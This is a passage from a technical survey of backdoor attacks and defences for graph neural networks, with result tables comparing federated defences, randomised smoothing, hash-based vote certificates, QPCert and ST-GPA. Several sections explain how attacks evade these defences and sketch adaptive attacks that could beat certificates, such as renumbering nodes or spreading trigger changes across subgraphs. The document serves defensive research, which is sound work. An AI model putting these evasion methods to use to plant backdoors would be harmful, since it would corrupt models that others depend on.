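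$$L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha L_{\text{att}} + \beta L_{\text{rel}}$$

$L_{\text{sup}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The other two terms compare attention values and the relations between layers, as in GraphNAD, except that MultiKD measures these relations by cosine similarity. The method relies on backdoored models behaving normally on clean graphs, so that even a malicious teacher can provide useful knowledge.

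The experiments used ten clients, five of them chosen at random in each round. Half of the training data that the attacker controlled carried triggers. The table gives ASRs for UGBA and for Opt-GDBA, an attack from *Distributed backdoor attacks on federated graph learning* (2024) that optimises a separate trigger for each malicious client. (The same paper proposes a certified defence.)

| Dataset | Attack | None | FLAME | FoolsGold | FedTGE | MultiKD |
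|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | UGBA | 73.9% | 8.2% | 13.3% | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| PROTEINS | Opt-GDBA | 82.3% | 12.3% | 15.7% | 34.7% | 0.5% |
| NCI1 | UGBA | 89.1% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| NCI1 | Opt-GDBA | 80.1% | 58.5% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| DD | UGBA | 98.9% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 81.2% | 8.0% |
| DD | Opt-GDBA | 78.5% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 72.6% | 6.8% |
| AIDS | UGBA | 89.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 64.6% | 3.6% |
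| AIDS | Opt-GDBA | 44.6% | 43.2% | 50.3% | 17.0% | 1.1% |

FLAME and FoolsGold defend reasonably well against UGBA on three datasets but not at all on AIDS. Opt-GDBA evades both defences on every dataset except PROTEINS, perhaps because its malicious clients use different triggers and so send different updates.

MultiKD's lowest figures are hard to explain. PROTEINS, NCI1 and DD have two classes, and the repaired models misclassify 24% to 31% of clean graphs. They should therefore put a fair number of triggered graphs in the target class through ordinary mistakes, unless nearly all their mistakes go the other way. MultiKD's loss involves no triggers, so unlike RIGBD and PRAETORIAN, it cannot suppress these mistakes by unlearning.

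Zhang, Wang and colleagues also gave the clients differently distributed data. FedTGE then made two of the four attacks stronger, raising UGBA's ASR from 66% to 96% and that of a simple subgraph attack from 37% to 49%. It may have excluded honest clients with unusual graphs, which would have this effect. MultiKD kept all four ASRs below 10%, but its clean accuracy was only 59% to 63%. This was eight points below FedTGE under UGBA and ten points below under Opt-GDBA, though the paper describes it as slightly below FedTGE in some cases.

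MultiKD needs clean graphs (5% of the test set in these experiments) and a trustworthy server. *Fend for Yourself!* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GBHINDER, which needs neither. Each honest client repairs the global model it downloads, using what its own model learned in earlier rounds as a reference. This should cause fewer false alarms than comparing clients with each other. It would presumably work less well if the backdoor entered in the first rounds, before the client had a clean reference.

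None of the attacks on MultiKD was designed to evade it. A malicious client receives the global model in every round, so it could train its own model to match the global model's attention values on clean graphs while keeping the backdoor. For federated learning in general, *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) proposes testing defences against an adaptive attacker with full information, since a defence that withstands this attacker should withstand any attacker who knows less.

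## Guarantees at prediction time by noise and voting

The defences described so far are supported only by experiments, whose results a new attack can overturn. A certificate is a proof that no manipulation within a stated limit can change a prediction, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. One way to obtain a certificate without changing the trained model is to have it classify many incomplete copies of a graph at test time and take a majority vote. The defender hopes that most copies contain too little of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

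### Voting over random copies

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier steadier by classifying many randomised copies of its input and returning the most common label. Zhang and colleagues applied it to graph classification in the same paper that introduced SBA. To classify a graph with $n$ nodes, the defender makes $d$ copies of it. For each copy, they pick $z$ of the $s = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes at random, keep any edge that joins a chosen pair and delete all other edges. The model classifies each copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

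How large a trigger can the vote survive? Suppose that the trigger adds or deletes edges at $R$ of the $s$ pairs. A copy that includes none of these pairs is the same with and without the trigger, so its vote is the same too. In the worst case, every other copy switches to the target label. If the correct label had a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph, it keeps its majority as long as

$$p - \left(1 - \binom{s-R}{z}\Big/\binom{s}{z}\right) > \frac{1}{2}$$

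where the ratio of the two binomial coefficients is the probability that a copy misses the trigger completely.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 copies and kept 10% of the pairs in each, which makes this probability about $0.9^R$. The defender can only estimate $p$ from the votes, and even if all 100 copies agree, $p$ could be as low as 0.933 at the paper's 99.9% confidence level. The condition then becomes $0.9^R > 0.567$, which holds for up to five changed pairs. Three nodes have three pairs among them and four nodes have six, so with these settings the guarantee covers triggers of at most three nodes, however large the graph is. Keeping only 1% of the pairs would extend it to about ten nodes, but the model would have to classify graphs that had lost 99% of their edges.

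The triggers in the experiments were much larger. On the Twitter dataset, where the average graph has 63 nodes, smoothing lowered the ASR of a 13-node trigger by 39 percentage points, from about 82%. It also lowered clean accuracy by two points. With a 19-node trigger, the ASR fell by less than one point. Each copy keeps about a tenth of the trigger's edges, which is roughly six for the smaller trigger and 14 for the larger one. Fourteen edges may be enough to activate the backdoor.

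Even the 39-point drop was measured without a guarantee, because no certificate covered 13 nodes. The backdoor also still partly worked, with an ASR of about 43% (35% in one of the paper's tables), whereas a clean model mistakenly put 19% of untriggered graphs in the target class.

Smoothing also requires the defender to train the model on incomplete graphs. When Zhang and colleagues skipped this step on the Twitter dataset, the clean model's accuracy under smoothing was 48% and the backdoored model's ASR was 97%. The dataset has two classes of almost equal size, so the backdoored model was probably assigning nearly every incomplete graph to the target class.

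### Smoothing against newer attacks

More recent tests on node classification come from Pan and colleagues, who used a version of smoothing designed for changes to edges. These are the ASRs under smoothing:

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 53.0% | 52.6% | 40.8% | 38.7% |
| UGBA | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| DPGBA | 51.7% | 64.6% | 97.3% | 47.0% |
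| SPEAR | 85.6% | 87.1% | 96.8% | 83.3% |

Without a defence, all of these figures were above 92%. Smoothing therefore weakens the subgraph attacks considerably, except for DPGBA on Flickr, but it stops none of them. It lowered clean accuracy by five to eight points on Cora and two to six on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but by less than one point on PubMed.

RIGBD, which also deletes edges at random, did much better against the three subgraph attacks. It looks for disagreement between runs, so only some runs need to lose the trigger, whereas a majority vote works only if most of them do. RIGBD also retrains the model against the trigger, while smoothing leaves the backdoor in the weights.

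SPEAR withstands smoothing, as it does RIGBD, because its trigger is in the victim's features. ABARC, the attack from *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, also relies on features. In graph classification, it picks a share of a graph's nodes at random and shifts their features above the average, without changing any edges. The altered graph must stay similar to the original, no value may exceed the range already present in the graph, and whole numbers must remain whole. In the paper's example, the attacker changes the atomic number of two of a molecule's ten atoms to 6, a plausible value. The altered molecule's cosine similarity to the original is 0.703, just above the minimum of 0.7.

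For node classification, ABARC rewrites the victim node's most important features and removes edges to its neighbours so that the neighbours dilute the trigger less. The paper reports an attack success rate of over 94% against randomised smoothing, more than 7% above earlier attacks. ABARC alters more nodes in larger graphs, so in a large enough graph it would also exceed the limit of any certificate that covers only a fixed number of trigger nodes.

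### Why a valid certificate can coexist with a successful attack

None of these results contradicts the mathematical guarantees, because a certificate for five changed edges does not cover a trigger that changes 60, and a certificate for edge changes does not cover a trigger made of features.

The guarantee also assumes a fixed, trained model. It means that the model makes the same prediction for two versions of a test graph, but that prediction could be wrong. If training on poisoned data has caused the model to misclassify some clean graphs, smoothing can certify those mistakes. A separate proof is needed to bound the effect of poisoned training data.

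A certificate can even guarantee the attacker's label, because the defender sees only the graph that arrives, which may already contain a trigger. Suppose all 100 copies of such a graph receive the target label. The calculation then proves that no change to five or fewer pairs would alter this label, including a change that removed part of the trigger. The original graph therefore either differed from this one at more than five pairs or would have received the target label anyway, but the defender cannot tell which.

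### Giving each change a single vote

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) divide the graph in a fixed way instead of using random copies (*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses*). They developed the defence for federated learning, but it works at test time and applies to any graph classifier.

The defender divides a test graph into $T$ subgraphs using a hash function such as MD5, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The hash of a node's index determines which subgraph receives that node's features, and the hash of two nodes' combined indices determines which subgraph receives the edge between them. Every subgraph contains all the nodes, but each edge appears in only one subgraph, and each node's features are set to zero in all but one. The model classifies every subgraph, and the majority vote is the prediction for the whole graph.

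If an attacker changes one edge or one node's features, this affects one subgraph and so at most one vote. Suppose that the winning label $y$ has $T_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $T_z$. The worst that $m$ changes can do is to move $m$ votes from $y$ to $z$, so $y$ still wins if

$$T_y - m > T_z + m$$

The largest number of changes that the vote is certain to survive is therefore

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

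With nine subgraphs and a vote of 7 to 2, this gives $m^* = 2$. Two changed votes leave 5 to 4, and a third reverses the result to 4 to 5. (Ties go to the class with the lower number, and if that is $y$, the $-1$ disappears from the formula.)

This guarantee covers features as well as edges. It holds with certainty, whereas smoothing has a small chance of error because it estimates $p$ from a sample. Yang and colleagues also prove that the rule is tight, meaning that for any larger number of changes there is some model whose prediction would flip.

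The limit applies to the total number of altered nodes and edges. A trigger that rewrites the features of four nodes and connects them all can make up to ten changes, four to nodes and six to edges. With 30 subgraphs and two classes, the winning class needs at least 25 of the 30 votes to survive it. A five-node trigger of this kind can make 15 changes, the most that even a unanimous vote can withstand.

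The proof also assumes that the nodes keep their numbers. Renumbering the nodes does not change the graph's meaning or a GNN's prediction, but it would change how the hash function divides the graph. An attacker who submits their own graph could try many numberings and choose a favourable one without making any change that counts under the theorem.

### The attack behind the zero

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on models backdoored by their own attack, Opt-GDBA. Opt-GDBA learns to score each node's importance from its edges and features, and puts the trigger on the highest-scoring nodes. Other learned functions then determine the trigger's edges and features, taking the malicious client's index as an additional input.

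When a fifth of the clients were malicious and triggers had four nodes, Opt-GDBA achieved ASRs of 78% to 99% on six datasets, compared with 40% to 63% for random distributed triggers. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the attacker added triggers to all test graphs, apparently including those already in the target class. In most settings with three- or four-node triggers, another 200 rounds of training on clean graphs lowered the ASR by only a few points.

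Under the certified defence, the "certified backdoor accuracy" was 0% on all six datasets, for every number of subgraphs, share of malicious clients and trigger size tested. The vote never returned the target label for test graphs on which Opt-GDBA had previously succeeded. Despite its name, the figure is an ordinary ASR for one attack that was not designed to beat the vote, and it does not guarantee that the defence will stop other triggers.

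The defended model also labelled 100% of these triggered graphs correctly on four datasets, and 96% and 92% on the other two. Those four are the datasets with two classes, where a graph from outside the target class is labelled correctly whenever it is not assigned to the target class. Their perfect scores therefore follow from the zero attack success rate and are not additional evidence.

The actual guarantee concerns clean graphs. Certified accuracy at size $m$ is the share of clean test graphs that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any $m$ changes. On BITCOIN, a set of transaction networks, certified accuracy for 13 changes was 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50. Accuracy without an attack or a defence was 73%. In some cases mentioned in the paper's abstract, certified accuracy for 20 changes is close to normal accuracy, but this requires at least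 40 subgraphs.

More subgraphs allow a larger margin but leave less information in each. If the defender divides a graph with 20 nodes and 30 edges into 30 subgraphs, the average subgraph has one edge and the features of less than one node. A model may well predict the same class for all of them, which would produce a wide margin even though the prediction depended little on the graph. A model that always predicted one class would have an unlimited certificate, and its accuracy would equal that class's share of the data. This share is exactly 50% in the version of the Bitcoin data that Zhang and colleagues used, so certified accuracies of 44% and 58% are not impressive.

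Yang and colleagues tried to make the votes more informative by having honest clients fine-tune the model on subgraphs. Certified accuracy rose on BITCOIN, MUTAG and PROTEINS but fell on the three datasets with larger, denser graphs.

Malicious clients could train the model on subgraphs that contain only a fragment of the trigger, so that one altered node or edge would be enough to win a vote. Since the hash function is public, they could also choose changes that fall into different subgraphs. Ten such changes would turn a vote of 22 to 8 into 12 to 18. The certificate would remain valid, because it does not cover ten changes at that margin, but the ASR might be well above zero. The paper does not report testing such an attack.

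### Voting when the model is a black box

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GraphProt*, consider a defender who rents a model from a company and can only send it graphs and read the answers. GraphProt first looks for unusual nodes. It splits the graph's nodes into two clusters by their connections and again by their features, and deletes any node that is in the smaller cluster both times. It then draws several small subgraphs, sends each one to the model and takes the majority label. There are three ways of drawing them:

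- GraphProt-R picks 20% of the nodes at random.
- GraphProt-T groups the nodes by their connections and picks one node from each group, so that the sample covers the whole graph.
- GraphProt-TF does the same, then keeps a random 80% of the features and sets the others to zero.

The table gives ASRs for GTA with five-node triggers on a GCN. Numbers in brackets are the percentage points of clean accuracy lost compared with an unpoisoned model. GraphProt used five subgraphs per graph.

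| Dataset | No defence | Smoothing | GraphProt-R | GraphProt-T | GraphProt-TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.8% (0.7) | 40.5% (1.7) | 19.5% (4.1) | 14.2% (1.9) | 5.8% (4.9) |
| ENZYMES | 97.1% (1.7) | 42.3% (1.5) | 27.1% (3.7) | 14.3% (2.8) | 9.7% (7.5) |
| DHFR | 100.0% (2.2) | 52.5% (0.6) | 23.5% (4.0) | 17.6% (2.9) | 14.0% (6.9) |
| NCI1 | 99.5% (2.2) | 27.6% (1.1) | 19.4% (3.2) | 15.2% (2.7) | 16.4% (4.6) |
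| PROTEINS | 74.4% (0.2) | 32.8% (0.6) | 18.5% (5.2) | 11.2% (3.6) | 19.7% (4.1) |
| COLLAB | 94.4% (1.9) | 31.2% (1.3) | 16.2% (3.4) | 17.4% (5.1) | 19.1% (7.9) |

GraphProt had a lower ASR than smoothing on every dataset but usually reduced accuracy more. Much of the remaining ASR may have little to do with the backdoor, because GTA's triggers also worked on an unpoisoned GCN 9% to 21% of the time. Against SBA and an attack based on small recurring patterns of edges, GraphProt's three versions had ASRs of 9% to 27%.

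The results depend on the trigger making up a minority of the graph. The average AIDS graph has about 16 nodes, so GraphProt-R gives the model samples of three nodes. If five of the 16 belong to the trigger, a sample contains about one trigger node on average, and only 2% of samples contain nothing else. When the attacker used triggers of about eight nodes, half the average graph, the ASR against all three versions rose sharply.

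Only GraphProt-R has a certificate, and it covers smaller triggers than those in the table. The argument resembles the one for smoothing. If the defender draws $k$ nodes with replacement from a graph of $n$ nodes, the chance that the sample misses a trigger of $r$ nodes is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^{k}$$

With $n = 16$ and $k = 3$, 54% of samples contain no trigger node when the trigger has three nodes, and 42% when it has four. A four-node trigger therefore reaches most samples and could in the worst case change most votes, so no guarantee that holds for every model can cover it. GraphProt-R's success against five-node triggers is an experimental result that its certificate does not cover.

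The certificate also needs many more queries than the defence. With five votes, even a unanimous result shows only that the winning label's true share is above 25%, at the confidence level Zhang and colleagues used. *GraphProt* used 1,000 subgraphs per graph for its certified results, and certified accuracy was 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1. A model that always predicted the more common class would score about 80% on AIDS and at least 50% on NCI1, which has two classes, and its certificate would be unlimited.

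The paper presents the certificate as its defence against adaptive attacks but reports no tests against such attacks. Its threat model lets the attacker control training, so the attacker could train the model to respond to a single trigger node. If five of 16 nodes were trigger nodes, about 70% of three-node samples would contain at least one. If every such sample voted for the target label and the filter missed the trigger, the attacker would win a five-sample vote about 84% of the time.

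## Guarantees against poisoned training data

A full guarantee against backdoors has to cover both the poisoned training data and the trigger added after training. Certificates for test-time voting leave out the poisoned training data. QPCert provides a full guarantee for graphs by analysing the training mathematically, but only for small changes to node features and for graphs with few labelled nodes. ST-GPA, which trains many models on separate parts of the graph, can handle more labelled nodes but doesn't cover the trigger. A more general framework from 2026 covers both the poisoned data and the trigger, but its experiments use only images.

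### Two-level optimisation

To certify a prediction at test time, a defender has to show that one fixed function gives the same answer for every permitted version of its input. When the attacker can change the training data, every permitted version of the graph produces a different function. The search for the worst case then has a training problem inside it:

$$\min_{\tilde G,\,\theta}\; L_{\text{att}}(\theta, \tilde G) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde G \in \mathcal{A}(G), \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta', \tilde G)$$

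$G$ is the clean graph, $\mathcal{A}(G)$ the set of graphs the attacker could turn it into, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the training loss. $L_{\text{att}}$ is positive while the prediction for a particular test node is unchanged. The outer level minimises $L_{\text{att}}$ to find the most harmful graph, and the inner level trains a model on each candidate. If the minimum of $L_{\text{att}}$ is above zero, no permitted attack changes the prediction.

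Trying every candidate is impossible because features can take infinitely many values. The problem is NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Training a neural network is far from linear, and the result depends on the random starting weights.

### From a wide network to a linear program

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, made the inner level manageable by replacing the GNN with a simpler model that behaves in the same way. Their method, QPCert, uses the neural tangent kernel,

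$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f(i),\, \nabla_\theta f(j)\rangle\big]$$

where $f(i)$ is the network's output for node $i$ and the average runs over random starting weights. The kernel measures how far a training step on node $j$ also moves the output for node $i$. In an extremely wide network it stays constant during training, so the defender can calculate it in advance. With a suitable loss, the trained network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares a new example with the labelled ones:

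$$f(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

Here $t$ is the test node, $m$ the number of labelled nodes and $y_i$ a label of +1 or −1. Training determines the weights $\alpha_i$, and $C$ is their upper limit.

Suppose that a test node has a kernel value of 0.9 with a node labelled +1 and 0.4 with a node labelled −1, and that both weights are 1. The output is 0.5, so the prediction is +1. If the attacker can shift each kernel value by 0.1, the output is still at least 0.3. With shifts of 0.3 it can fall to −0.1, which reverses the prediction. The attacker's changes also affect the weights, however, because they come before training. QPCert accounts for this in four steps:

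1. Remove the inner level. Training an SVM is a convex problem, and a set of equations and inequalities, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, identifies its solutions exactly. They put every labelled node in one of three states. Its weight is 0 and $y_i f(i)$ is at least 1, its weight is $C$ and $y_i f(i)$ is at most 1, or its weight lies in between and $y_i f(i)$ is exactly 1.
2. Encode the three states with two yes-or-no variables for each labelled node.
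3. Bound the kernel. Features enter it only through the inner products of nodes' feature vectors. If the attacker can move the vectors of nodes $i$ and $j$ by a distance of at most $\delta$ each, their inner product changes by at most $\delta\|x_i\| + \delta\|x_j\| + \delta^2$. For vectors of length 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 0.21. QPCert carries such bounds through the kernel's formula, which also contains the graph's edges, to get a lower limit $Q_{ij}^L$ and an upper limit $Q_{ij}^U$.
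4. Replace each product $\alpha_j Q_{ij}$ with a new variable $Z_{ij}$ that must lie between $\alpha_j Q_{ij}^L$ and $\alpha_j Q_{ij}^U$.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that some variables must be whole numbers, and standard software can find its minimum. Step 4 lets the solver choose each $Z_{ij}$ separately, so the solver may use combinations that no actual features could produce. QPCert therefore never certifies a prediction that a permitted attack could change, but it may fail to certify a safe one. When Gosch and colleagues compared the certificate with an actual attack, the results nearly agreed for small $\delta$ and diverged for larger values.

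*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same approach for an attacker who changes only labels. Its certificate, LabelCert, is exact, and it does not need to bound the kernel because the kernel does not depend on the labels.

### Which attacks QPCert covers

QPCert allows the attacker to change the features of untrusted nodes, each by at most $\delta$. In its backdoor settings, the attacker can also change the features of the test node, which joins the graph after training, so the guarantee covers poisoned training features and a trigger together. It doesn't cover false labels, new nodes or new edges, so it doesn't apply to GTA, UGBA or DPGBA. GCBA and PerCBA, the clean-label attacks in the DShield tests, change only features, so the guarantee could cover them, but only if their changes stayed within $\delta$.

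The defender must also know which nodes to trust. In the paper, an untrusted share of 10% means that the defender has verified the other 90% of the nodes the attacker might have reached. Knowing only that the attacker has poisoned 10% of those nodes, at unknown positions, is not enough. A defender who has verified nothing must treat every node as untrusted, and Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may then be too pessimistic.

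The guarantee holds with certainty only for an infinitely wide network. For a network whose narrowest layer has $h$ units, the output differs from the SVM's by an amount of order $\ln h/\sqrt{h}$, with high probability. Without the unknown constant factor, this is 0.52 for 64 units and 0.09 for 10,000. An error of 0.5 could change the predicted class, since the sign of the output decides it. A defender can avoid the problem by using the SVM itself, as in the paper's experiments.

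### Small graphs and the effect of connectivity

The program has two yes-or-no variables per labelled node, so QPCert suits graphs with few labels. Gosch and colleagues mainly used Cora-MLb, with 1,235 papers from the citation network Cora-ML, and WikiCSb, with 4,660 Wikipedia articles. Each has two classes and ten labelled nodes per class. Certifying one node on Cora-MLb typically took between a few seconds and a minute on one processor. On the full Cora-ML, with 2,995 nodes and seven classes, it took between a minute and ten hours on two processors, and the paper covers only 100 test nodes. (It gives 20 labelled nodes per class for this graph, but its count of unlabelled nodes fits ten.)

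Even when all the labelled nodes were untrusted, QPCert certified some predictions on both two-class graphs, whereas a certificate that allowed unlimited changes to those nodes could not certify any. Every GNN in this test had a higher certified accuracy than a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses only a node's own features.

Most GNNs also beat the MLP when the attacker could poison unlabelled nodes and add a trigger to the test node. This is a harder test for the GNNs, because the MLP does not train on unlabelled nodes, so only the trigger can affect it. The GNNs presumably did better because they average the test node's altered features with those of its neighbours. GIN and GraphSAGE, which the paper describes as adding up messages, had the lowest certified accuracy of the GNNs. With seven classes, the certificates covered smaller changes, and only one GNN beat the MLP when the attacker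 poisoned unlabelled nodes.

Gosch and colleagues studied connectivity by generating random graphs with 200 nodes and varying the number of edges. With more edges, a GCN's certified accuracy was higher for small feature changes and much lower for large ones. The turning point was $\delta = 0.05$, or 5% of the distance between the two classes' average values for a feature. Extra clean neighbours protect a node, but a fifth of the unlabelled nodes in this experiment were untrusted, so extra edges also brought in more poisoned neighbours. WikiCSb, whose nodes have about 31 neighbours on average, fits this pattern, since certified accuracy on it could fall sharply when only 2% of the unlabelled nodes were untrusted.

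### Why plain partitioning fails on graphs

Voting avoids the need to analyse training. In deep partition aggregation, a method for images, a hash function divides the training set into $k$ parts, and the defender trains one model on each. A poisoned image can affect only one model, and so only one vote, which means the vote-margin rule for divided test graphs also applies here. Even a unanimous vote withstands at most $k/2$ changes, which is a reason to use many parts. With 1,000 parts of 50 images each, the method reached a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels on the image dataset CIFAR-10.

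Graphs have far fewer labels to divide among the parts. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 40% of Cora-ML's nodes labelled, 281 parts would have four labels each, too few to cover the seven classes. Even with 80 parts, the vote's clean accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN.

Dividing the edges also leaves too few in each part. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges in these experiments, so each of 50 parts would get about 160, and most of the 2,810 nodes would have none. A GNN without edges is no better than an MLP, which classifies 74% of Cora-ML's test nodes correctly. Changes to edges cannot affect an MLP because it ignores them, so a certificate against such changes is useful only if it gives a certified accuracy above 74%.

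PGNNCert, an earlier certificate from Li, Pang and colleagues' *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), covers changes to edges, nodes and features but does not meet that standard. When Gosch, Chen and colleagues ran its code with 60 parts, its certified accuracy against edge changes was below the MLP's accuracy on every graph they tested. They also note that its guarantee for features applies only to graph classification, because in node classification every part contains every node.

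### Pseudo-labels and synthetic edges

ST-GPA ("self-training graph partition aggregation") fills the gaps in each part with labels and edges that it generates itself. When it divides the labels, each part keeps the whole graph, so the few labels can spread along the edges:

$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha\,\tilde A\,S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha)\,Y$$

$Y$ records the part's labels, $S$ holds each node's score for each class, and $\tilde A$ here is the adjacency matrix scaled by node degrees. Each round passes scores between neighbours and renews the scores of the labelled nodes. ST-GPA then gives a pseudo-label to the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class, trains a GNN on the enlarged set, and adds the GNN's most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels. Spreading labels first works best because it requires no training, whereas a GNN trained first would have only about ten labels to learn from if Cora-ML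 were divided into 80 parts.

When ST-GPA divides the edges, each part keeps all the labels. ST-GPA trains a GNN on each part and adds edges between the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently puts in the same class. Since it generates these edges from that part's data alone, a false label or edge can still affect only one vote.

The method assigns each label to a part using a hash of the node's features, and each edge using a hash of the features of the two nodes it connects. An attacker therefore gains no advantage by renumbering the nodes, unlike in the test-time method that hashes node numbers. However, the features must be clean, because changing them could move many labels and edges to other parts.

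In one comparison, clean accuracy was about 80% with divided labels, 76% with divided edges and 67% with both divided. The paper mostly plots certified accuracy as curves, but it gives numbers for a comparison with LabelCert on a two-class version of Cora-ML:

| Method | 5% of labels changed | 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 36.2% ± 1.4 |
| LabelCert | 68.7% ± 6.8 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

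The two methods perform about equally well here, though ST-GPA's result for 5% varies a lot between runs. According to Gosch, Chen and colleagues, LabelCert is practical only with about 20 to 40 labels, so 10% means two to four false labels. ST-GPA's label certificate also works on OGB-arxiv, but its edge certificate requires too much computation for that graph. Both rely on homophily. On artificial graphs, they started to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

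A less obvious weakness of the edge certificate is that its models hardly use the graph's genuine edges. With the default of 800 parts, each model for Cora-ML gets about ten of them, and ST-GPA can add up to 20 times as many synthetic edges as the original graph contains. Nearly all the structure the models use therefore comes from features and labels, which is partly why they are hard to attack through the edges. Their clean accuracy of 76% is only slightly above an MLP's.

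### A trigger after training

ST-GPA covers only label and structure poisoning. Every part contains all the nodes and their features, so a new trigger node would reach every model. The test nodes are already in the graph during training, and false edges attached to them at that stage count towards the limit, but the guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that the attacker attaches after training.

ST-GPA can prove that poisoning has not changed the prediction for a clean test node. This leaves a serious gap for backdoors, because an attack could preserve every such prediction and still succeed whenever the trigger appears.

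*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a guarantee that covers the trigger as well as the poisoned training data. The defender sets limits on the number of poisoned training examples, the changes to each one's features and label, and the change to the test example. The defender then draws a small random sample of the training set, adds noise to its features and sometimes its labels, trains a model on it and classifies a noisy copy of the test example. The defender repeats this thousands of times and takes the majority vote, which extends randomised smoothing to the whole training process.

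An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. In this case, it compares the random samples that a clean dataset would produce with those that a poisoned one would produce. If the two are close, the shares of the vote must be close too. Suppose that each sample contains $k$ of the $n$ training examples, drawn with replacement, that $m$ of the $n$ carry poison, and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest possible shift in a label's share of the vote is then at most

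$$\sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{te}}^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of drawing $s$ poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$ limit the changes to training and test features, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With samples of 100, 1% of the data poisoned, both limits equal to 1 and $\sigma = 2$, the sum is about 0.27. A label with 80% of the vote would therefore keep at least 53%. The framework can also use other divergences that give tighter bounds.

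Rose and Oprea tested the framework on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, not on graphs. For telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, certified accuracy against backdoors was over 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without drawing samples gave no useful certified accuracy when more than 0.5% was poisoned. Still, a model that always answered "1" would score about 50%. The limit on feature changes was also small, equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

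The framework treats training examples as separate, which suits graph classification better than node classification. In a single large graph, leaving a poisoned node's label out of a sample does not stop the node from sending messages to its neighbours. The defender would have to remove the node itself, which also removes some of the structure the GNN relies on. The framework also assumes that the attacker replaces existing examples without adding any, so it would have to be extended to cover attacks that add trigger nodes.

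### Certified limits and actual attacks

None of these methods covers the experiments' most common kind of attack, which adds trigger nodes both before training and at test time. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues mention an earlier certificate against injected nodes, but it applies only to poisoning, not backdoors.

The limits would often be too low even if an attacker connected victims to existing nodes instead of new ones. The table uses the victim counts from Dai and colleagues and assumes that each trigger has three nodes, up to three edges between those nodes, and one edge to the victim. ST-GPA's limits are half the number of parts it used, or could use, when dividing both labels and edges.

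| Graph | False labels | Added edges | Changes in total | ST-GPA's highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 10–40 | 20–50 | about 5 |
| PubMed | 40 | 40–160 | 80–200 | 100–125 |

These limits apply only when the vote is unanimous. If 250 models voted 200 to 50, the prediction would be safe against only about 75 changes. On small graphs such as Cora, Gosch, Chen and colleagues report almost no certified accuracy against even one false label or edge when an attacker can tamper with both. If only labels can be falsified, a guarantee could cover ten victims, because a split into 80 parts can withstand up to 40 changes.

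The guarantee from Rose and Oprea's framework assumes a limit on the share of training examples that are poisoned. In the DShield experiments on Cora, ten victim nodes are about 4% of the roughly 270 labelled nodes. That is twice the 2% at which the framework certified just over 45% of images that each showed one of two digits.

For QPCert, the size of each change matters more than the number of victims, because QPCert can treat every labelled node as untrusted. When the attacker poisoned unlabelled nodes in Cora-MLb, most GNNs had higher certified accuracy than an MLP only up to about $\delta = 0.1$. In Cora's original features, adding one word to a paper changes one value from 0 to 1, a distance of 1, and SPEAR rewrites about 29 values. QPCert's experiments replace these features with numerical summaries of the papers' abstracts, so the distances are not directly comparable. The number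 of victims would still affect computing time. The 565 victims in some OGB-arxiv experiments would alone require 1,130 yes-or-no variables, compared with 40 for the whole of Cora-MLb.

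## Backdoors in heterogeneous graph models

Almost all the defences described so far are designed for homogeneous graphs, but many real networks are heterogeneous, such as a bibliographic database containing authors, papers and conferences. Three backdoor attacks designed for heterogeneous graphs appeared in 2025. Adapted versions of Prune, OD and several other defences failed to stop two of them, and the paper on the third reports no tests of defences. As of October 2026, the Cluster-based Structural Defense (CSD) appears to be the only backdoor defence designed for heterogeneous graphs, and it had little effect on the attack built by the same researchers.

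### Node types, metapaths and three models

DBLP, a bibliographic network often used as a test case, has 4,057 authors, 14,328 papers, 20 conferences and 7,723 terms. Edges link each paper to its authors, its terms and its conference, and the model has to predict each author's research area.

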